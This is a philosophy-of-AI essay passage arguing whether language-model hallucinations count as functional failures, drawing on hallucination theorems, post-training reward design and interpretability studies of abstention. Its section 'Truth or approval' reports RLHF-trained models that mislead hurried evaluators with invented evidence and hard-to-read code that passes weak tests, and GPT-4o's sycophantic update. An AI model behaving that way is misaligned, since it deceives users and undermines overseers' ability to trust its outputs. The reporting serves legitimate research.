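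On either view, one can doubt the step from the model's function to what it needs to represent. Someone whose job is to predict, word for word, what a newspaper will print tomorrow will do better if she follows politics and the weather, so she needs to know about more than words. But if the newspaper is going to print that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the correct prediction is "Sydney". Her knowledge of the world helps her predict, but her success depends only on matching the printed words.

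Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the "proximate" function of a language model and distinguish it from "ultimate" functions that prediction might serve, such as describing the world accurately. They argue that pre-training can give some internal states ultimate functions, at least in limited domains. It is harder to see how pre-training could give the whole model the function of telling the truth, because the feedback depends on which token came next in the document. Once that token is fixed, facts about Australia make no difference to the loss.

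This also helps with the indeterminacy problem. In Fodor's pond, every small, dark, moving thing was a fly, so we couldn't tell from the frogs' history whether their signal was about flies or about small, dark, moving things. But in training text, the probable and the true differ wherever somebody wrote something false.

### Case 1 in numbers

Suppose that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times in the training text, followed by "Canberra" 90% of the time and by "Sydney" 10% of the time. If p stands for the probabilities that a model gives, its expected loss on the next word is

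−[0.9 × ln p(Canberra) + 0.1 × ln p(Sydney)]

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. It is then 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats, and no model can do better without further clues, because the text itself varies. Here are three models that divide their probability between the two cities in different ways:

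| Probability of "Sydney" | Expected loss (nats) | Effect of further training | "Sydney" if software samples at random | "Sydney" if software always takes the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.470 | Raises the probability | 1 time in 100 | Never |
| 10% | 0.325 | None on average | 1 time in 10 | Never |
| 60% | 0.876 | Lowers the probability | 6 times in 10 | Always |

The model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 1% produces the falsehood least often under random sampling, but it is a worse predictor than the 10% model, and further training would make it produce "Sydney" *more* often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training gives a base model a truth-directed function.

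(A real model takes the surrounding text into account. It might give "Sydney" much less than 10% in something that reads like an encyclopedia, and much more in a list of wrong answers from a geography quiz. The same reasoning then applies to each kind of text separately.)

When the 10% model produces "Sydney", the output is false but the prediction is perfect, because the model gives the word exactly the probability it should. In that sense, premise 3, that a false output can be perfectly probable text, is true here. The 60% model produces the same false sentence but predicts poorly, since it gives "Sydney" six times the probability it should. Anyone who believes that prediction is a base model's only function should count this poor prediction as a failure. It is also a malfunction if a storage fault has changed the parameters. If the network was too small to learn the right proportions,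 the fault lies in the design.

The verdict on the 10% model depends on the sampling rule. If the software always takes the most probable token, the model never produces "Sydney". If the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9, it keeps only "Canberra", but with a threshold of 0.99 it keeps "Sydney" too. Whether a perfect predictor ever produces this falsehood therefore depends on a setting that someone chooses after training.

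It is unclear which sampling setting is right for "producing probable text". If the phrase means producing the *most* probable text, then every "Sydney" from the 10% model is a failure, though one caused by the sampling rule rather than the parameters. If it means producing text that resembles the training text, the software should produce "Sydney" about one time in ten, and it fails if it always chooses "Canberra".

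We can't use pre-training to choose between these, because during pre-training the model only gives probabilities and doesn't generate any text. As Butlin notes, its outputs at that stage don't affect its later inputs. Strictly speaking, pre-training supports only the claim that a base model's function is to give good probabilities, which isn't quite premise 2. On this narrower view, a single output of "Sydney" is little evidence about whether the model performed its function, just as one rainy day doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong to give a 10% chance of rain.

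Treating prediction as the model's function gives sensible results in the two control cases. The gibberish in case 4 is a failure. A good predictor should allow for the sentence about Sydney in case 3, because stories contain many sentences that would be false as statements of fact.

### False outputs from true text

In that example the falsehood was already in the training text. But Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang prove, in the paper behind OpenAI's account of hallucination, that a base model which fits its training text in the usual way will produce errors at a certain minimum rate, even if that text contains none.

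The proof compares generating text with an easier task, judging whether a given piece of text is valid. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. Someone prepares a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random from E. The model can take this test if we count a string as "accepted" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If m is the proportion of items that this method misjudges, then

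error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the chance that a string sampled from the model is an error. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration: the difference between how often the model generates strings that it would accept and how often such strings occur in the training distribution.

The method can go wrong in two ways:

- It may accept errors. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a large share of E, those errors together make up at least that share of what the model generates.
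- It may reject valid text. If δ is small and a large share of the training distribution falls below the threshold, then a similar share of what the model generates does too. Valid strings below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, and the rest must be errors.

Adding the two gives the result.

For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ should also be small, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the strings above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down or up would reduce the loss. Such an error should therefore be gone once training has settled at a minimum. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

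A second theorem gives a number for facts that follow no pattern. Suppose that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and that the training text sometimes answers a question and sometimes has "I don't know". Let the singleton rate be the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

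where the number of wrong answers is the smallest for any question. With 100 million training examples about birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound comes to 18%. The theorem also describes a method of training that would keep the error rate to about 20.1%, so there isn't much room between the two.

A model may well have learned a birthday that it saw once, but the share of these singletons gives an estimate of how often a question will concern someone whose birthday never appeared in training. Alan Turing devised this estimate. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species she has caught only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that her next butterfly will belong to a species new to her.

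### What the theorems assume

The proofs assume a finite set of plausible strings and training text without errors. Assuming error-free text favors the models, since real training text contains falsehoods that they can copy. The theorems also assume that questions come from the same distribution as in training, and the second theorem assumes that there is only one way to write each fact. They don't assume that the model is a transformer or that it predicts one word at a time.

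They also count errors by sampling from the model's own probabilities, so the sampling rule matters again. Suppose 80% of the birthday questions in the training text are answered with a date and the other 20% with "I don't know". For someone whose birthday it has never seen, a good predictor gives "I don't know" a 20% probability and spreads the remaining 80% over 365 dates, about 0.2% each. Random sampling then produces a wrong date nearly 80% of the time. If the software instead chose the most probable complete answer, it would output "I don't know" for these people and the right date for everyone whose birthday is in the training text, so it would never produce a wrong date.

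Software that chooses one token at a time may not find that answer. If dates start with the day and each digit is a token, the dates from the 10th to the 19th of every month begin with "1" and together have a probability of about 26%. That is more than the 20% for "I don't know", so the software starts writing a date and then has to finish it.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier result of this kind, without prompts or "I don't know" answers. They observed that any model that gives every string some probability will occasionally hallucinate, so the interesting question is how often. *Innovation* (2026) examines their bound and separates the claim that hallucination must occur from the claim about its rate. For a calibrated model, the rate is roughly the probability of all the statements that didn't appear in training, but the margin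 of error grows with the size of the training text. Once the text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, the bound is uninformative without a further assumption about probabilities. The original result also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, though Kalai and Vempala consider a weaker version in which the chances can differ from the average by a limited factor.

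These theorems put premise 3 in some doubt, although they are often cited to support the claim that false outputs are normal. If the training text contains no errors, false strings are improbable under the distribution the model is trained to match. A wrong birthday is probable only under the model's own distribution, and a perfect predictor would never produce it. The invented court decision in case 2 is similar. Legal writing rarely cites invented decisions, so a base model that continues a brief with one has predicted badly, even if it has learned the format of citations perfectly.

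### Expected errors and normal errors

Drawing on Heidegger, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that a transformer must always continue the text and cannot abstain, which makes hallucination inevitable and therefore "not an incidental defect but a defining limit". But a model can continue a text with "I don't know". OpenAI's researchers point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem implies only that such a system would be badly calibrated, and they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

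Being inevitable doesn't make an error normal in the sense that matters for function. Nearly all sperm fail to fertilize an egg, but each of these still fails to perform its function. Similarly, a good theory of why base models get birthdays wrong doesn't make the wrong birthdays successes. Whether they are successes depends on what the model is for and why the error was to be expected.

When the 10% model produces "Sydney", it is reproducing an error found in the text, so it has done nothing wrong as a predictor. With an unseen birthday, the model does fall short as a predictor. If the text gives a date, the model's loss on it is at least ln 365, or 5.9 nats, while a model that had learned the birthday could have a loss close to zero. But the date could not have been learned from the training text, so the model failed without being defective, like the sperm.

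Other errors can be expected from a model's design. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. They can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and the two beginnings are equally common, a trigram model will be wrong at least half the time, however well it is trained. This limitation is a design flaw even though it is predictable.

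The theorems could help distinguish some of these errors. Suppose a base model gets 40% of birthdays wrong when the best method would get about 20% wrong. Missing facts then explain only about half of its errors. The rest might come from a network that is too small, a training run that stopped too early or a damaged file, and the only way to find out which is to examine the model and its history. Developers also change the error rate after pre-training, but not always for the better, because, as OpenAI argues, many of the tests they use reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

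## Whether post-training adds a function of telling the truth

In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, a language model performs its proximate function if it predicts the right tokens reliably enough. It can do this and still fail at an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately, just as a taxi driver can steer well and still take a passenger to the wrong airport.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training gives a model ultimate functions that depend on how the world is. Their argument has four steps:

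1. Post-training rewards outputs that meet certain standards, and factual accuracy is one of them.
2. Whether an output is accurate depends on the world, and not only on which words usually follow which.
3. Training strengthens the internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and they help by carrying information about the world.
4. So these states have the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent the world when they get it wrong.

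They illustrate this with a simplified case in which judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers then train the model on these preferences using direct preference optimisation.

The base model from the previous section gave "Sydney" a probability of 10%, in line with its training text. Preference training would push this figure towards zero, since the judges always prefer "Canberra", and the model would become a worse predictor of what people write about Australia.

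Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is about internal states because they want to know whether a model's words refer to anything. On the selected-effect theory, the argument extends easily to the whole model. If training kept a model's parameters partly because they led to accurate answers, then giving accurate answers is one of the model's functions. A false answer fails at this function, however probable it was, but it need not be a malfunction. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model can have the relevant states even if it occasionally hallucinates.

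Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, come to a similar view by asking whether AI systems can assert things. They require that a system's outputs have descriptive functions, meaning roughly that the outputs are supposed to be true or informative, and that the agents the system deals with be able to sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, having support in a source), may meet it, but they fail the second.

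Williams and Bayne (2024) explain why in *Chatting with Bots*. People can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and raters' judgements shape some chatbots during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot, since it probably isn't conscious and doesn't care about anything. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, yet it would be odd to say that anyone has sanctioned it or that it asserts anything.

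A thermometer cannot assert anything, but its function is to show the right temperature, and a wrong reading is a failure. So an assistant could have the function of giving true answers even if it cannot assert them.

### Is post-training too small to matter?

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if fine-tuning, "a relatively marginal procedure", decided whether a model's states are about anything. He argued that fine-tuning is not why today's models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this confuses whether a system's states have meaning with how impressive its outputs are. Many simple organisms have internal states with meaning, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without having any such states.

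Post-training is also less marginal than it used to be. It took about a sixth of the training time for the larger Olmo 3 model. Within a year of launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to it, each with new post-training. Brief training can also change a model drastically. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on the correct answers to a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 83.0% to 16.3%.

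The amount of training is probably the wrong measure of function. A penguin's flipper owes most of its anatomy to ancestors that flew, but its function is swimming. The comparison is imperfect because penguins no longer fly, whereas developers want to keep most of what pre-training produced. Both direct preference optimisation and the usual kinds of reinforcement learning include a term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. This suggests that post-training adds a function and leaves the old one in place. If so, the two can conflict, as the functions of the addict's reward system do in Garson's example.

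Post-training also makes premise 2, that a language model is for producing probable text, harder to interpret. A base model's probabilities estimate how documents continue. After reinforcement learning, a model gives higher probabilities to the kinds of answer that earned rewards, and its probabilities are no longer supposed to match any body of text. If "probable text" instead means whatever the model itself makes probable, then every model produces it, regardless of what the model is for.

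### Truth or approval

The judges in the simplified case care only about accuracy and never make mistakes. Real raters are often in a hurry, and they may like an answer because it is confident, long or flattering. So perhaps training selects for answers that please raters, and favors true answers only when raters like them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the score used in training, which is an automatic imitation of human judgement.

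In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. One version was trained on a score that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another on a score based on general preferences between chatbot answers. In a second task, a model wrote programs, and its training score depended on the two simplest tests for each program because the human evaluators would mostly rely on a few simple tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

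The researchers then hired 35 people to evaluate the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to evaluate the programs, with ten minutes for each. They paid more for correct judgements. RLHF barely improved correctness in any version, but it had these effects on the evaluators:

| Task and training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Rise in approval of wrong outputs (percentage points) |
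|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, score made for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 |

With the task-specific score, people judged the answers less accurately than chance. The trained models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote harder-to-read programs that passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

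The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. But the experiment shows that ordinary training can increase approval without increasing accuracy, even when nobody intends to mislead.

Something similar happened with GPT-4o, a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following its published rules, and for pleasing users. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.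 OpenAI later added that several changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI published no figures on whether the update also stated more falsehoods, so the episode is better evidence about approval than about accuracy. It also involved a second kind of selection, in which a company keeps some versions of a model and discards others. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off. The company then removed it for being sycophantic. Someone who looked only at the reward signals would miss this selection.

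If post-training selects for approval, the strict reading of premise 2 is still false, because pleasing people is a different function from producing probable text. But a falsehood that convinces its reader would then be a success. This is close to what Bergstrom and Ogbunu meant when they wrote that ChatGPT's makers built it to impress and persuade.

### Can any reward select for truth?

One could even argue that no training of this kind rewards truth. If a judge wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training rewards the answer "Sydney". Once the judge's verdict is fixed, the facts about Australia make no difference to the reward. Likewise, an automatic check rewards whatever matches its answer key. Similar reasoning in the previous section counted against the idea that pre-training gives a base model the function of telling the truth.

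However, a developer who finds "Sydney" in an answer key as the capital of Australia will correct it, because the key is meant to record right answers. A document that calls Sydney the capital is still an accurate record of what somebody wrote. So rewarding "Sydney" is a failure of the grading, but correctly predicting it in that document is not a failure. If a training procedure is meant to produce models that answer correctly, its models have what Millikan calls a derived function of answering correctly, even if some of the grades were wrong.

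A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, and that record is correct even if the answer is false. A reward can be classed as a reward for truth if giving it to a false answer would be a grading mistake. Answer keys meet this standard, but thumbs-up ratings don't, because they reward approval. Paid evaluators' ratings meet it if the evaluators are instructed to judge accuracy, even if they do so badly. One could therefore say that the training in Wen and colleagues' first task was for correct answers but failed to produce them. On this view, a model's function depends partly on what developers want from their grading, which the section on designers' intentions discusses.

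### Scoring that rewards guessing

Even accurate grades can teach a model to state falsehoods. OpenAI's researchers observe that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing a birthday correctly can expect 0.05 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than a similar model that never hallucinates and says when it is unsure. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

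Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" earns a points. A model whose best answer has a probability p of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) points from giving it, so answering pays only if

p > (a + c)/(1 + c)

Under the usual scoring, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses a full point and "I don't know" still earns zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

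Wei and colleagues trained models with that second rule, using +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, with another language model doing the grading. They compared this with a right-or-wrong rule that gave −1 to both wrong answers and "I don't know", and also tried other rewards for "I don't know". The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on factual questions that it could answer with the help of retrieved documents. The second column comes from the formula above.

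| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Replacing the right-or-wrong rule with a reward of 0 for "I don't know" halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by less than four percentage points. On the hardest questions, which almost no version could answer, the model trained with the 0 reward was wrong 15.5% of the time and otherwise answered "I don't know". The model trained with the right-or-wrong rule was wrong nearly every time.

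The thresholds in the second column are only a guide, because the method compares answers with each other. For each question, the model generates a group of answers, and each answer receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". Under the right-or-wrong rule, both get a reward of −1, so both have an advantage of 0. If the wrong answer instead gets −1 and "I don't know" gets 0, their advantages are −1 and 1. But if the group contains "I don't know" and a right answer, "I don't know" has a negative advantage, so training makes the model less likely to avoid questions it can answer.

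This method resembles selection much more closely than pre-training does. The model's own answers produce the feedback, and whether training favours an answer depends on the other answers in its group. This comes close to Garson's requirement that the members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting, though what lasts here is a tendency to answer in a certain way.

Right-or-wrong scoring selects for right answers, since only they earn points, and a wrong guess is a failure. But it gives a false answer the same score as an admission of ignorance. A model trained this way may have the function of giving right answers but not the function of avoiding false ones. Wei and colleagues' rule selects for both behaviors.

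Developers who reward accuracy alone should therefore expect more right answers and, sometimes, more false ones. A reward for guessing could explain the combination Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5, but so could other causes.

### Evidence that would settle it

Behaviour alone can't show which function training gave a model. In a variant of the Swampman case, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a base model that happens to finish pre-training with the parameters of a fully trained assistant. It would behave like the assistant but lack any functions that the assistant got from preference training.

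The most direct evidence would be the training record. A developer could collect the cases in which the true answer differed from the one raters liked, and check which earned the higher reward. If the true answer usually did, this would support a function of telling the truth, and if the liked answer did, a function of winning approval. Cases in which raters liked the true answer, which may be most of them, can't distinguish these functions, just as flies that are always small and dark can't show whether a frog's signal is about flies or about small dark things. It would also help to know whether the developers corrected rewards that they found favoured false answers, since that would suggest they wanted true ones.

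Outsiders rarely see such records, but they can test a model with a different evaluator. If a model has learned to please hurried raters, its advantage should shrink when experts check its answers without a time limit. Wen and colleagues' models failed this test, since approval of their answers rose while correctness hardly changed. Wei and colleagues had three language models grade answers to the same questions, and the rate of wrong answers stayed between 18.2% and 20.2%. This makes it unlikely that their model had merely learned to please one grader, although all three graders could share some mistakes.

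A good reward scheme can also fail if the grader is poor. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with simple fixed rules, the trained model learned to answer "I don't know" to almost everything. It gave wrong answers only 3.6% of the time, but it hardly ever gave right ones. The fixed rules may have rejected right answers with unexpected wording. The developers wanted truthful answers, but the reward they used selected for abstaining.

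*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* holds that functions come from design, deployment and use. If so, the training record doesn't matter. The paper argues that researchers who study the insides of models usually want to explain how well the models do their present jobs, which may not match what training selected for. This is a good reason to recognise functions that come from deployment. But a company could deploy two assistants for the same job, one trained on answer keys and the other on thumbs-up ratings, and their training would still help explain why the second flatters its users.

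### The invented court decision and the short story

In case 2, an assistant invents a court decision for a lawyer. Whether the assistant has failed at a function it got from post-training depends on how its developers rewarded citations. If raters had three minutes and no access to legal records, a well-formatted citation would have earned the same reward whether or not the decision existed. Training would then have selected for citations that look right, and the invented one would serve that function. If the developers checked citations against a database of real decisions, training would have selected for citing real decisions, and the assistant would have failed to do so.

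Training may have rewarded accuracy only on subjects other than legal citations. Coelho Mollo and Millière may be too cautious in limiting their claim to the subjects on which training emphasised accuracy. Wei and colleagues trained their model on one set of factual questions, but its rate of wrong answers also fell on three other sets, and on the mathematics test it fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. This suggests that training had shaped a general ability to recognise when an answer is likely to be wrong. The function of such an ability could extend to new subjects, just as the rule for bee dances covers angles at which no bee has danced.

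Even if the invented decision is a failure, it may not be a malfunction. A model trained with right-or-wrong scoring has learned to guess even when it is unlikely to be right, and an invented citation could be a guess that failed, like one of the many sperm that never reach an egg. This explanation is weaker for a model trained to admit ignorance, because its training discouraged inventing a decision when it had almost no chance of being right. But every faithful copy of the model would assign the same probability to that citation, so the shortcoming seems to lie in the design or training, unless some part of the model is itself defective.

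Case 3, the short story that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, shows that a function of telling the truth can't cover every sentence. If judges always preferred the text with fewer falsehoods, training on their preferences would select against ordinary fiction. The selected-effect theory would then wrongly count the false sentence as a failure, even though the story gives the user what she asked for. Developers avoid this by judging stories as stories. Williams and Bayne note that people worry less about false statements when the prompt asks for fiction, and they treat fiction as one of several modes in which a chatbot can produce text. If rewards follow the same distinction, an assistant has the function of giving true answers to factual questions and a different function when someone asks for a story, and the sentence about Sydney fails at neither.

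## Parts of a model that can malfunction

Even if the strict reading of premise 2 is right, and a language model as a whole is only for producing probable text, its parts could have other functions. A bookmaker's business is for making money, but the clerk who records the football scores has the job of getting them right, because wrong scores cost the business money. If the clerk records a wrong score, something in the business has failed, even if the business makes a profit that day. Similarly, part of a model might have the function of tracking some fact, and it might fail at this while the model still produces probable text.

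### How prediction could select for tracking facts

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. A model predicting a physics textbook, for instance, would do better if some of its internal states tracked the physics. In their view, training keeps arrangements of parameters that reduce the loss, and an arrangement's function is whatever it does to reduce it. Unlike random mutation in evolution, gradient descent changes parameters in a direction that lowers the loss, but they don't think this difference matters to functions.

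Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that training should favour networks that keep track of the situation being described, because this is more efficient. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a network needs fewer parameters to track the situation and derive the likely wordings from it than to memorise each wording separately. They claim only that this happens in some limited domains.

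The main example in both papers is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any description of the board. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps. At its best, the network continued a game with a legal move 99.99% of the time. Yetman argues in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without a quarter of the tree of possible games still reached 99.98% on ordinary games.

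Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a separate program that classifies each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Its error rate was only 1.7%. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. If the activity recorded only the list of moves, a probe that had learned the rules could work out the board from them. The researchers therefore edited the activity as if a disc had changed colour, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

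If training kept this internal board because it helped the network predict legal moves, the board's function is to match the position in the game. It fails at this when it records a black disc as white, even if the network's next move is legal.

The argument is harder to apply to ordinary text. A list of Othello moves determines the position, which determines the legal next moves, but the facts about Australia don't determine what people write about it. An internal state that tracked which city documents call the capital would reduce the loss at least as well as one that tracked which city is the capital.

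Some texts seem to require both. A part that marks "Canberra" as the right answer would help a model predict a list of wrong answers from a geography quiz, because other parts could then make the word less probable. The same part would help with encyclopedias, where the word should be more probable. In both cases, it identifies the capital. It may track only what most documents call the capital, which is hard to rule out when most documents are right. If a base model has such a part, the model could produce "Sydney" in case 1 while the part correctly marks "Canberra", so a false output doesn't show that any fact-tracking part has failed.

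### When an internal state represents something

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a model represents some property of its inputs:

- **Information:** the activity carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

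Researchers can test for information with a probe. If Z is the property and h is the activity, the information that one carries about the other is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity is known. A probe that does well on new inputs shows that this quantity is fairly large. To test for use, researchers remove the information, leave the activity otherwise unchanged, and check whether the model does worse. For misrepresentation, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers shift the activity until the probe's prediction is correct. If the model then does better, this is evidence that it had been misrepresenting the property.

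Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. In the example, a researcher blames an internal state that classifies "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, correcting that state should correct the judgement.

According to Harding, an incorrect state can arise because something went wrong in the layers that produced it, or because those layers worked properly on unusual inputs. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply "malfunction" more loosely, to any neuron in the visual system that signals an edge where there is none. But one of their examples is Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people with healthy eyes and brains see edges that aren't there.

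Yetman would drop the misrepresentation criterion, because whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure. A map of Toronto that is accurate only for the highways is as useful as a perfect one to a driver who stays on the highways. This may be a good reason to leave the criterion out of a definition of representation, but we need it here, because a state can fail by being wrong only if it is capable of being wrong.

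In Harding's tests, though, the standard of correctness comes from a task that the researcher chooses. The tests would also give the same results for a network that had the same parameters by chance, without training. They show what a state does now, which is enough to establish a causal-role function, but a selected-effect function also depends on why training kept the state.

### A mechanism for declining to answer

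Scott Logic argued that if false outputs were abnormal, some mechanism should prevent them under normal conditions. Researchers at Anthropic appear to have found such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that tend to occur with some recognisable subject, and traced how these affect one another and the output.

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the assistant apologises and says it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this reply. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the assistant answers "Basketball". When researchers artificially activated the known-name features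 in the question about Batkin, the assistant named an apparently random sport.

The same mechanism may explain a fabrication that nobody induced. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the assistant gave the title of the paper that introduced AlexNet, which Karpathy did not write. Several known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the assistant declined to answer. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model could not correctly name one of his papers.

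That is a single example, and the account has gaps. The interventions had to be very strong, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the assistant decline the question about Jordan.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested the models on facts about each. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a model's internal activity x as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

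x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is how strongly that direction is active (usually zero), and b is a constant. For each direction, the researchers calculated the difference between how often it was active on known items and how often it was active on unknown ones. They selected the directions that best separated known from unknown items across all four kinds of item. The best "unknown" direction was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and for "Turquoise Submarine", a nonexistent Beatles song.

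To find out whether these directions affect answers, the researchers added a multiple of one of them to the activity of the smaller model's chat version as it responded to 100 questions about unknown items. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented facts about a made-up player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The added multiples were about twice as large as the activity itself, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the directions can affect answers than that they ordinarily do.

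In a related chat model, the researchers also found a direction along which values tend to differ between right and wrong answers. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, these values would identify the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model answered all of these questions, so it sometimes gave a wrong answer even though it contained a sign that the answer was doubtful.

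Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigate why such signs have so little effect. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, such as questions about a passage that leaves out the answer. Just before a model produced its first token, they calculated

Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an admission of ignorance)

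A model favours answering if Δ is zero or more. On average, the models favoured answering 27% of unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for one model to 41% for another. But Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models contained information about whether a question was answerable.

Nguyen and colleagues traced Δ to a small share of each model's parts, typically about 5%. Parts in the earlier layers raised the chance of answering, and parts in later layers lowered it, often by too little. Making the parts that promote answering ten times stronger almost eliminated mistaken refusals, but making those that promote declining even 1,000 times stronger hardly reduced mistaken answers. They call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

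This differs from the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model declines by default and a familiar name switches that default off. Both accounts could be correct, because they concern different models and a question can be unanswerable without containing an unfamiliar name. But it is too early to assume that every assistant has Haiku's mechanism.

### Is the misfire a malfunction?

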